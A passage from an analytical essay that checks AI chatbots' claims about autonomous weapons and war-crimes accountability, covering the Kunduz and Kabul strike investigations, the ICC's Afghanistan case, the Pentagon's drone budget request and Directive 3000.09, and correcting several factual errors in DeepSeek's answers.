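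CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, announced the results of the army's investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 65 witnesses and over 3,000 pages of evidence. The investigators blamed human error made worse by faulty procedures and equipment, along with fatigue and the pace of operations. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of the personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But the military said this was not a war crime, because nobody involved knew the building was a hospital.

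The Pentagon's investigation of the Afghan hospital strike identified 16 people, including a general, for possible discipline, but the published report doesn't name them. The penalties included removal from command, reprimands and retraining, but no courts-martial. Eckel (2016) reported in *Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime* that Doctors Without Borders, which called the attack a war crime, wanted an independent inquiry and that the Pentagon refused.

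More than 170 people and families received payments. The Washington Examiner's *Military punishes 16 troops in Afghan hospital attack* gives the amounts as $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury. A nurse who lost an eye and an arm called his $3,000 "insulting", according to WGBH (2016). At the reported rate, payments for the 42 deaths would have totaled $252,000. The Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

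The Kabul strike took place on August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal and three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops at the airport. A drone crew followed a white Toyota for hours, believing its driver belonged to the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then admitted its mistake 19 days after the attack, once reporters had traced the driver.

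Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the Kabul drone strike and found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He described "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reports that his team interviewed 29 people, that he also blamed confirmation bias, and that the full report was classified.

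The Pentagon disciplined nobody. Its spokesman said there was "not a strong enough case" for personal accountability, according to TRT World's *'God will punish them'*. The Pentagon promised the family a condolence payment, but in May 2023 The Intercept's *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* found some of the survivors struggling in California without the payment. Drop Site News later reported that they had still received nothing and were living on food stamps.

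Neither weapon was autonomous, since people picked both targets and fired. A military can evidently blame a process and punish nobody even when no AI is involved. After Kunduz, however, the military reviewed a similar chain of errors and still found 16 people to consider for discipline.

Intent seems to have mattered more than the length of the chain. The soldiers convicted over My Lai and Abu Ghraib had been deliberately cruel, while those who made mistakes at Kunduz received only administrative penalties and those at Kabul received none. Autonomous weapons would probably kill most of their civilian victims by mistake, so Kabul is a better guide than My Lai to whether anyone would be punished.

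### The court in The Hague

DeepSeek's answer also states that the International Criminal Court "has never even opened a formal investigation into U.S. conduct". This is false.

Afghanistan joined the International Criminal Court in 2003, so the court could pursue Americans for crimes there. In 2017 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked for permission to investigate the Taliban, Afghan government forces, the US military and the CIA. A panel of judges refused in April 2019, partly because it expected little cooperation from the governments involved. On March 5, 2020, the court's appeals judges overruled the panel and authorized the investigation. The allegations against Americans mainly concerned the torture of detainees, some of them held in secret CIA prisons in Europe, so a trial would probably have settled little about air strikes.

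In September 2021 Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, announced that he would concentrate on the Taliban and the Islamic State and "deprioritise" the rest, citing limited resources. He set the American part aside without formally closing it or charging anyone.

The United States followed through on the threat of sanctions against the court mentioned in DeepSeek's answer. President Trump authorized sanctions in June 2020, and in September his administration applied them to Bensouda and one of her colleagues. President Biden lifted them in April 2021. Trump issued a new order in February 2025, and by the start of 2026 the sanctions covered 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors. They freeze any assets these people have in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them.

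Most of the later sanctions responded to the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. But the administration sanctioned three judges for their role in the 2020 decision on Afghanistan, about four years after Khan dropped the American part of the case.

The corrected history supports much of DeepSeek's argument, because an American case did open but was later abandoned, and Washington punished the judges who had allowed it. But a government that thought international accountability was pure fiction would have had little reason to punish them. The court also issued an arrest warrant in 2023 for the leader of another powerful state, Vladimir Putin, though it has no police force to arrest him.

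### If there was nothing left to lose

Isackson can't both warn that autonomous weapons will end accountability and hold that there was never any to end.

DeepSeek's answer describes autonomous systems as "making permanent" an existing problem. This suggests one possible defense of the criticism, which is that autonomous weapons might do harm by preventing accountability that would otherwise have come later. Similarly, a prisoner whose ten-year sentence becomes a life sentence is no less free today, but he has lost the prospect of release. This defense requires some reason to think accountability was coming, though, and an "unbroken record of impunity" suggests the opposite.

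ChatGPT's restatement of Isackson's argument, in Part 2 of the Fair Observer series, is a better correction. In this version, accountability for dominant military powers is already "so weak and selective" that more automation could make it "functionally negligible". The argument is now consistent, and it fits a record in which a lieutenant was imprisoned but a captain was not.

Autonomous weapons could greatly reduce accountability even if punishment is already rare. Suppose one wrongful killing in 20 leads to some punishment, and autonomous weapons reduce this to one in 200. The share that goes unpunished would rise only from 95 percent to 99.5 percent, but nine out of ten punishments would disappear. Nobody knows the real rates, and ChatGPT's answer doesn't estimate them, so the repaired claim is reasonable but untested.

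The historical cases also suggest how accountability could be lost. Courts have convicted lieutenants and sergeants but almost never presidents, defense secretaries or four-star generals, so accountability is nearly a fiction only for those at the top. Autonomous weapons would mostly replace people in the lower ranks. If those are the only people courts convict, removing them from the attack would leave only superiors whom courts have almost never convicted.

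Replacing soldiers with autonomous drones would also remove people who could refuse an order or report what happened. At My Lai, one soldier refused to join in the shooting, another refused to hand over his machine gun, and a helicopter pilot landed and flew some of the villagers out. The army began its inquiry because Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about the massacre from men who were there, wrote to Congress and the Pentagon.

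Fewer convictions wouldn't always mean less accountability. Drones don't kill out of anger or fear, so there might be fewer crimes to punish. To repeat My Lai with drones, somebody would have to direct them to attack everyone in the village, and a prosecutor could charge that person with murder. The Abu Ghraib convictions are irrelevant to this question because the guards abused prisoners already in custody.

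Published investigations and compensation are also at risk, mainly because of government decisions about secrecy and money rather than autonomy. People made the decisions in both Kunduz and Kabul, but the military released a long, redacted report on Kunduz and kept the one on Kabul classified. Payments to victims nearly stopped after 2019, while people were still choosing the targets, and the Pentagon has since cut the offices that deal with civilian harm. A government could investigate a drone's mistakes openly and pay the families if it wanted to.

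### What a machine could record

Autonomous weapons could make it easier to find out who decided what. At Calley's trial, much depended on whether Medina had ordered his men to kill women and children. Medina testified that he had told them not to. Some of the men at his briefing remembered him giving the order, but most couldn't remember any such order. Calley also claimed to have received orders by radio. One of Medina's two radio operators was sure that no order to kill civilians had gone out, and the other couldn't remember.

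A captain who launches an autonomous drone has to give it instructions that software can store. The log could include the target description, the search area, the time limit, the software version, the name of the person who approved the launch, and the pictures the drone took before it fired. In the case of the farmer's pickup, an investigator could use the log to see whether the captain's description was too broad or the software had mistaken irrigation pipes for rockets, without having to rely on a frightened sergeant's memory.

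The Kabul investigation shows how recorded data can be useful in timing events more precisely than any witness could from memory. Said's team had weeks to study the footage that the crew had interpreted within hours, and found evidence of a child in the area two minutes before the strike, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

But the same footage led to no discipline, and the public saw video of the strike only after *The New York Times* sued for it, as the ACLU noted at the time. Evidence can also be withheld during a trial. A congressional committee had questioned witnesses about My Lai behind closed doors, and the House refused to give their testimony to Calley's lawyers. The Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction, but five judges dissented because they thought the secrecy might have made the trial unfair. Secrecy can therefore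 put a sound conviction at risk as well as protect the guilty.

A log also has technical limits. It may include the software's 94 percent confidence score for a rocket truck without the reasons for that score. A drone that crashes into its target destroys the data stored on board, and jamming can stop it from sending a copy first. The army could still keep the captain's instructions, which it has before the launch, but it might lose the last pictures of the pickup.

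Whether logs would help therefore depends mostly on rules written before the first strike. The army would have to keep the launch instructions and test results for years, design its drones to send back pictures whenever they have a link, and give all of this to investigators outside the chain of command. The command that carried out the Kabul strike did the first review of it, and another part of the Pentagon did the second. Victims' lawyers would also need some way to see the records, even if a judge had to read the secret parts for them. Under such rules, the farmer's widow could learn more about her husband's death than officials have told the Ahmadi family about the Kabul strike.

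## Whether the money would widen the gap

Keeping logs and paying independent investigators would cost money, and the DAWG request included plenty. DeepSeek's later answer, in Part 1 of the Fair Observer series, instead treats the size of the request as evidence against the Pentagon, calling it "a conscious decision to prioritize mass and speed" over human judgment and legal review. The answer doesn't discuss what the Pentagon planned to buy. According to the Pentagon's breakdown, only about 40 percent of the money was for drones and the software that would let them work together.

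### What the $53.6 billion would buy

Officials have used three figures for what is nearly the same money. DAWG's whole request was $54.6 billion, of which $53.6 billion was to come through reconciliation. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "about $50 billion" for autonomous and robotic systems, according to Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026). He was rounding down the reconciliation money, not asking for more. (ExecutiveGov places his $50 billion outside the 2027 budget request, which makes it sound like an extra sum, but the Pentagon counts reconciliation toward its 2027 total.)

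The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the $53.6 billion as "Drone Dominance", also the name of a much smaller program that began in December 2025. The money has five parts.

| Part | Amount | Share | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.9 billion | 31.4% | Uncrewed systems for air, land, the sea surface and underwater |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | 26.9% | Defenses for more than 250 sites |
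| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | 25.2% | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8.4% | Software and controls that let machines work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | 8.1% | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |

The purchases would add the most armed drones, but the Pentagon gives no models or quantities and keeps further details classified. For a rough sense of scale, ExecutiveGov reports that the smaller program set out to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, $16.9 billion would buy about 5.7 million. The real number would be far lower because boats and submarines cost much more, but Hegseth's talk of eventually fielding millions of systems was not absurd.

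Many of these machines would not be autonomous weapons. Some would probably carry only cameras or supplies, and soldiers would steer others all the way to their targets.

The $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy has more to do with who chooses a target. It includes "intent-based tasking", in which a commander states a goal and software assigns tasks to the machines. The amount of money is a poor measure of the software's importance, because once the software exists, the Pentagon can copy it onto any compatible drone, including drones bought with other funds.

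Counter-drone weapons mostly shoot at machines, but defensive weapons can also kill people by mistake. The crew of the USS Vincennes thought they were defending their ship when they shot down an airliner. Containers and leased depots don't choose targets. The money for personnel could narrow the accountability gap if it produced more people who know how to check a machine's recommendations.

None of the five descriptions mentions legal review, civilian harm or investigations of mistaken attacks, though collaborative autonomy includes some testing. Investigations would cost little by comparison. One percent of the $53.6 billion, or $536 million, could pay more than 500 investigators $200,000 a year each for five years.

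Congress would also have had trouble checking how the Pentagon spent the money. In July Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, complained that a single budget line contained $54 billion without specifying the quantities, types or uses of the drones. "It appears they haven't figured that out yet," he said, according to The Cipher Brief's *The $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Without a Strategy*. Democrats already had a similar complaint about the $150 billion the Pentagon received through reconciliation in 2025. Senator Chris Coons wanted officials to explain how they were spending it before asking for more, according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026).

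Harrison and Coons asked about accountability for spending, which is different from accountability for killing. But if members of Congress don't know which autonomous weapons the Pentagon has bought, they can hardly ask how well those weapons distinguish civilians from soldiers.

The money would have gone out fairly slowly, although DeepSeek's answer also calls the request a forced march. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that the Pentagon would spend only $15 billion of the $350 billion in 2027, $102 billion in 2028 and $113 billion in 2029. If the drone money followed the same pattern, the Pentagon would spend about $2.3 billion of it in the first year. Some obstacles would remain however much it spent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that mass-producing autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and those alternatives don't exist yet.

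### Few operators, many robots

The sentence that prompted Isackson's question was mainly about two projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Both were at an early stage, and DARPA was asking companies for ideas. According to Defense One, both projects were meant to let a few operators direct many more robots.

Through Materials for Physical Compute in Untethered Robotics, DARPA wants to develop robots that can reason without a connection to a distant data center. Many robots now depend on one, so they use battery power to upload video and lose time waiting for instructions. DARPA is looking for new approaches, down to the chemistry and physics of the materials. In Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence, robots would communicate directly with one another, form teams and divide up a mission among themselves.

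Both technologies could make a mistaken attack harder to investigate, although nothing in Defense One's account concerns choosing people to kill, and a robot that searches rubble could use either one. Suppose the captain sends out 12 drones to find the rocket trucks. One detects long tubes on a pickup, another classifies the engine as hot enough for a truck, and a third fires because it is closest. An investigator would have to piece together the decision from the data on three machines. If the drones had saved power by not sending video, the captain would have had no video to watch, and the investigator would have only what the drones had stored.

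The same technology could also prevent mistakes. A drone that can still reason after jamming cuts its radio link might detect the farmer's sons in the cab and call off the attack, while a simpler drone would keep going.

DeepSeek's answer misdates a figure it uses to explain the DARPA projects. It says that a single drone combat air patrol "today" requires nearly 150 personnel. Defense One was quoting an opinion article by David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, who gave that number for Predator patrols early in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018.

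The 150 people staffed continuous surveillance and included maintenance crews, linguists and communications technicians, so not all of them were judging each strike. An army could automate much of that support work without removing anyone who decides whether to fire. If it automated the work of pilots and image analysts, it would remove people who might notice a mistake.

### Drones without doctrine

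Petraeus and Flanagan used the Predator to make almost the opposite point from DeepSeek's. In *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake* (The Hill, 2026), they applauded the size of the request but worried that the military would buy autonomous weapons faster than it could train people to use them, as it once had with Predators.

They said less than 2 percent of the money was for doctrine and integration, according to Small Wars Journal, and asked Congress to reserve at least 5 percent for doctrine, training and force design. They also wanted the Pentagon to use feedback from the field in its purchasing, and wanted regular reports on how quickly it applied the lessons.

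Petraeus and Flanagan's target of five percent of $54.6 billion is about $2.7 billion. The Pentagon had listed $4.3 billion for force generation, so the request already met the target if all of that money counts. But force generation also includes upkeep and systems integration, and the Pentagon hasn't published how much would go to writing doctrine or training commanders. Petraeus and Flanagan's article appeared on the day the Pentagon presented the budget, so they may have worked from different figures.

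Their complaint is about waste, but it matters for accountability too. They noted that the military was not yet training enough leaders to turn a commander's intent into instructions a machine can follow. In the farmer's pickup example, that means describing a rocket truck in a way that doesn't also fit a pickup full of pipes. A captain who never learned to do this has a fair excuse for getting it wrong, so the fault lies with whoever gave her the drones without the training.

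If the money is wasted on drones that sit in warehouses because nobody can operate them, Fair Observer's prediction becomes less likely, since unused drones will not kill anyone. An army that has learned to launch thousands of drones but not to supervise them would be more dangerous.

Other commentators that spring were closer to Isackson's concern. The Cipher Brief's April opinion piece supported the investment but reported that Roger Wicker and Mike Rogers, the Republican chairmen of the two armed services committees, had warned against such a large reorganization without a strategy for ethical and operational oversight. Defense One's May 22 commentary called human oversight of thousands of drones a "mathematical impossibility", but whether it is depends on timing. A modest staff can review every target if a thousand drones each find one over a day, but not if they all do so in the same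 minute.

### Ten thousand attacks

A hypothetical example shows what a much larger force might do to accountability. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks with autonomous drones, and the drones misidentify the target in 1 percent of them. Then

expected mistaken attacks = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Both numbers are invented. Some of the 100 attacks might be reasonable mistakes that broke no law, but suppose all were wrongful because the army skipped checks it could easily have made.

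Each of these attacks would be harder to review than a rare mistake. Investigators interviewed 29 people about the Kabul strike, and at that rate 100 strikes would take 2,900 interviews. Someone would also have to find the 100 mistakes among 10,000 attacks. Reporters uncovered the mistake in Kabul, but they could not investigate every burned pickup along a front line.

But the total number of mistakes would be much easier to predict than any single one. If each drone has a 99 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, 10,000 attacks will almost certainly include between 70 and 130 mistaken ones. An official who approved the drones for that many attacks after seeing the test results can't claim that the deaths were a surprise, even though the captain who launches one drone can truthfully say that it was very likely to be right.

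The errors might not be independent, because every drone in the fleet could run the same software. A flawed program could mistake pipes for rockets wherever farmers carry them, whereas a tired soldier makes that mistake once. The total could then far exceed 130. But a shared flaw is easier to notice and correct, and after the first few pickups were hit, anyone who kept using the software without fixing it would be knowingly taking the risk.

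Large numbers therefore shift the case for blame from the people nearest to each attack toward those who approved the weapon. Being far from the attack doesn't by itself excuse those who gave approval. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* treats AI as the latest step in a long trend that includes artillery, strategic bombing and long-range missiles, all of which moved attackers farther from the people they killed without changing who was responsible.

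A court would probably not convict that official, but Congress could demand a public explanation of the number or refuse to pay for more drones. To do so, it would need the error rate and the number of attacks, but the Pentagon's budget documents contain neither.

### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Supporters of autonomous weapons would ask how many mistakes people would make in the same 10,000 attacks. If human crews were wrong 2 percent of the time, they would make 200 mistakes, 100 more than the drones.

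The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, explains how such an improvement might come about. Some military AI systems combine data from many sensors and analyze patterns of movement to detect civilians passing through an area. Others look for the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. They can pause an attack when they find a risk.

Such a system might have saved the hospital in Kunduz. The gunship's crew had taken off early without the list of protected sites, and software that compared the building's location with an up-to-date list could have warned them within seconds.

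This is a good argument for putting AI in the targeting process, but a weaker one for letting a machine choose the target. A warning system can stop an attack just as well when a person has picked the target, and that person can still be held responsible for the decision. To justify full autonomy, its supporters would need to show that machines choose targets better than people who have the same warnings.

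The evidence is also thin. The Belfer Center writes that these systems can "potentially" reduce misidentification, which describes what they are designed to do, not how often they succeed in combat. A fair test would compare human crews and autonomous drones on similar targets, under jamming and in bad weather, and count the attacks each group wrongly made or called off. The Belfer Center also warns that the unfinished rules for these weapons make violations more likely.

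A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. Suppose human crews carry out 3,000 attacks and make mistakes in 2 percent of them, or 60. If cheap drones let the army carry out 10,000 attacks with an error rate of 1 percent, there will be 100 mistakes. Halving the error rate reduces the total only if the number of attacks less than doubles. Hegseth wants to go from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands, and although many of them would never attack a person, the error rate would have to fall a long way to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

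A weapon could also kill fewer civilians and still leave nobody accountable for the deaths it did cause. Many people would accept that trade, and the farmer's widow might have preferred it if it had saved her family. Fewer deaths would be a reason to use the weapon despite an accountability gap, but they wouldn't be evidence that there is no gap.

### The money runs out of road

All of this assumes that the Pentagon gets the money. It took a large risk by requesting nearly all of it through reconciliation. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, told reporters in April that reconciliation gave the Pentagon more freedom over when to spend the money and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology, according to Breaking Defense. But reconciliation also required Republicans to pass a party-line bill in an election year.

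Some leading Republicans disliked the plan. Mitch McConnell, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the annual defense spending bill, wanted the money in the regular budget even before the request came out. In May, members of both chambers' spending committees warned of a "big risk" to drones and munitions, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan*. By June, Senate appropriators were calling the plan "a terrible risk" (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*), and McConnell thought it safe to conclude that the bill would never exist.

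The House did adopt a reconciliation plan in July, by 216 votes to 214, but it was much smaller. KIRO 7's *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* reports that it set aside $60 billion for the Pentagon. Jodey Arrington, the chairman of the House Budget Committee, described it as "just bullets and bombs to finish the job" in Iran. Most of the $60 billion was for replacing munitions and paying for the fighting, so the plan would have left little for DAWG even if it had become law. The plan was only a budget resolution, the first step toward a bill, and was still stalled in the Senate in October, according to MeriTalk (2026).

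Hegseth promised in October to keep pushing for the full $350 billion whatever happened in the midterm elections. Republicans then lost both chambers of Congress, with Democrats due to take over in January. On November 18 John Thune, the Senate majority leader, still called it an "open question" whether his party could pass the money before then, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Coons, the senior Democrat on McConnell's subcommittee, thought there had never been a way to pass it.

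On December 5, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told an audience at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California that "next year we're not considering reconciliation as the path", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. He still hoped to reach a $1.5 trillion defense budget through "different vehicles", which he didn't specify. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that Hegseth asked Congress at the same event to fund autonomy and drones.

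This leaves DAWG's $1 billion in the annual bills, which Congress had not passed either. The government was running on temporary funding that expired on December 11. If Congress approves the $1 billion, it will be more than four times what the office received in 2026, but far less than 242 times.

The Pentagon's budget slides also list $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including one-way attack drones and aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. Most of this appears to be in the regular budget. Even without the $53.6 billion, the $20.6 billion would be about a quarter more than the $16.5 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems and counter-drone defenses in 2026.

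Officials have discussed ways to find more money. Hurst has acknowledged that some priorities might have to move into the regular spending bills or wait until the 2028 budget. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones, according to ExecutiveGov. Congress would have to approve much of this, but at $2,900 per drone, canceling a few fighters could pay for many drones.

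### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon is meanwhile building the organization that was supposed to use the money. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star general or admiral. This went further than the spring plan, which Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes as a lower-level command under an existing one. (Southern Command, which runs American operations in Latin America, has its own, separate Autonomous Warfare Command.)

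The new command would have powers that usually belong to the Army, Navy or Air Force. MeriTalk reports that it would have authority over buying and deploying autonomous systems, and that the Pentagon wants it to start work by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set a January 7 deadline for sending President Trump a nominee to lead the command.

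Creating a command of this kind requires a law. In June senators put a similar idea into their version of the annual defense policy bill, but by early December support for it looked "tenuous", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Under the memo's fallback, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

Such a command could improve accountability, because a single officer might decide which drones to buy, see the test results and control where the drones go. But the same officer would be under pressure to field drones quickly and would be best placed to notice that they were not ready. The mission statement Vincent quotes mentions speed, scale and cost, but not the law of war or civilians. The omission doesn't prove much, because the statement is one sentence in a one-page memo. Congress could still require someone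 outside the command to test the weapons and investigate mistakes, but it will have fewer chances to do so if Hegseth goes ahead by delegation instead.

The command might only supply the drones and leave regional commanders to launch them. It could then blame a failure on how an officer used the drone, while the officer blamed the drone itself. The law or order that creates the command would need to settle in advance who is responsible for what.

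### What a failed request leaves of the criticism

Isackson asked whether the budget "presages" the end of accountability for war crimes. By December most of the $54.6 billion had no route through Congress. The Pentagon never received that money, so it cannot yet have widened the accountability gap or caused unaccountable killing.

The request is still good evidence of what the Pentagon wants. Its leaders asked for the money in April, defended the request in October and were still asking in December. They also plan to build the command without the money. If they find a smaller sum elsewhere, the concern about autonomous weapons will still apply, but to a smaller force, and the number of mistakes to expect will fall in proportion.

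The delay could even help, since it may give the military another year to work out how to use these weapons before buying them in bulk, as Petraeus and Flanagan wanted. But if the Pentagon has to pay for drones out of its regular budget, it may cut trainers, testers and investigators, who are easier to cut than weapons already under contract. It reduced its civilian harm offices before it asked for this money, so a smaller budget would not necessarily narrow the accountability gap.

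## Whether the Pentagon removed its safeguards

The Pentagon depends on trainers, testers and lawyers to apply its rules for autonomous weapons. In Part 1 of the Fair Observer series, DeepSeek cited a January 2026 memo as its "smoking gun". The memo had supposedly removed the most important rule, the requirement for human judgment.

The public texts of the memo and the directive that contains the rule don't support the claim. The memo left the rule in place, and the rule never required a person to approve each attack. However, the Pentagon has cut some of the staff who carry out the rule, and in June the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

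### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and published its latest revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

According to the Congressional Research Service, the requirement for "appropriate" human judgment means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. They don't have to control it manually, and it can then choose its own targets. In a 2018 paper, the government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the battlefield.

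The jammed drone that killed the farmer could therefore have met the standard. The captain used her judgment when she chose the road, the time limit and the description of a rocket truck, even though nobody on her side saw the pickup. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had kept this ambiguous wording from 2012 when it could have clarified it.

Other parts of the directive are more definite. Testers must try the drone under realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. If the drone can't complete its attack within the time and area the captain intended, it must break off or ask for more instructions. Operators must be able to understand its controls.

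Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The head of research joins them for the first decision and the head of acquisition for the second. They must confirm, among other things, that:

- the design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risk to anyone who is not a target;
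- lawyers have reviewed the weapon;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways; and
- someone will watch for changes that could make it fail after fielding.

A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

Senior review isn't required for certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt.

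The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is broad. Software may find possible targets, rank them and even time the shot, as long as an operator selects the particular target or group. A general class, such as "rocket trucks", does not count as a particular group, so the captain's drone would need the senior review. A missile fired at a target from Project Maven would not need it, because a person accepts each target, even if that person has only 36 seconds to decide. The Maven case, DeepSeek's main example of scattered responsibility, therefore falls outside the strictest part of the rule that, according to its answer, the Pentagon dropped.

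CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this loophole by treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a single weapon system, which would require a new definition.

The directive also doesn't make any one person answerable for a weapon, though it adopts ethical principles under which Pentagon personnel remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. Investigators looking into a mistake would at least have some names to start with if they could see the approvals. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

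### What the January memo changed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memos on January 9, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) best fits DeepSeek's description. In that six-page memo, Hegseth orders the military to become an "AI-first" force.

The strategy never mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, but it didn't repeal the standard, because leaving a rule out of a general strategy doesn't cancel it.

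The strategy also has a classified annex, which could in theory go further, but a secret repeal of the directive is unlikely. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and the Congressional Research Service still described it as current policy in late March.

The memo's public text gives critics some grounds for concern. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and he told the Pentagon's AI office to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

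Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute, so an official could argue that the board may waive the tests and reviews it requires. An opponent could reply that the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review, and that a specific rule normally prevails over a general one. Hegseth could have prevented this dispute by exempting the directive, but he did not. Congress has some protection because a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver issued under the directive.

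In the memo's most concrete change, Hegseth gave the head of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services. A company that accepts this language can't forbid the Pentagon from using its product in ways the law permits.

The clause doesn't legalize any previously illegal attack. But neither American law nor Pentagon policy bans autonomous weapons, so a lawful use can include putting a company's AI model in one. Once the supplier's limits are gone, the main remaining limit is the Pentagon's directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reads the January order as implying that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

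### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. The order is good evidence that the directive was still in force, since Hegseth would not have needed to update a policy he had already scrapped.

A week later Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth about the planned update. Gallego (2026) called the directive "the core Pentagon policy document" on the subject and worried that a rushed revision could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. An ally might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could also trick a badly tested weapon into making such an attack.

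Gallego asked what would protect civilians in the countries where American forces are based, and whether DAWG had anyone assigned to work on civilian harm. He wanted answers by June 26. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

The update was due on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it, since it has to notify the defense committees but not the public. Until the text becomes public, nobody outside the government can tell whether the update keeps the human-judgment standard or names anyone responsible for a weapon's mistakes.

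Trump's memorandum doesn't require Hegseth to keep the human-judgment standard. It does require AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them as needed. Read literally, this definition would rule out the jammed drone, because the captain could neither monitor nor recall it. But the memorandum also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so Hegseth could use the memorandum to justify either a stricter directive or a looser one.

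The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons may change too. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they should be updated rather than replaced.

The memorandum has a section headed "Accountability", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes accountability as a "central pillar" of the policy. The key sentence begins, "Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies shall remain responsible and accountable". On its own, this seems to answer Isackson directly.

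But the rest of the sentence limits it to "these obligations", meaning the ones listed just before. Those obligations forbid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and protect Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but none concerns a farmer killed by mistake in another country.

So the sentence shows that the administration still expects people, not software, to answer for how agencies use AI in the United States, but it doesn't settle who answers for an unlawful killing. A captain's guilt would still depend on the law of war crimes and command responsibility, which a presidential memorandum can't change. The farmer's widow couldn't sue under the memorandum either, because its final section rules out any right that a private person could enforce in court.

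### A better candidate for the smoking gun

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the military chooses targets, without telling the public. Bloomberg obtained the document in June, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as having a human in the loop. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop instead. It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's rivals may require "completely autonomous systems".

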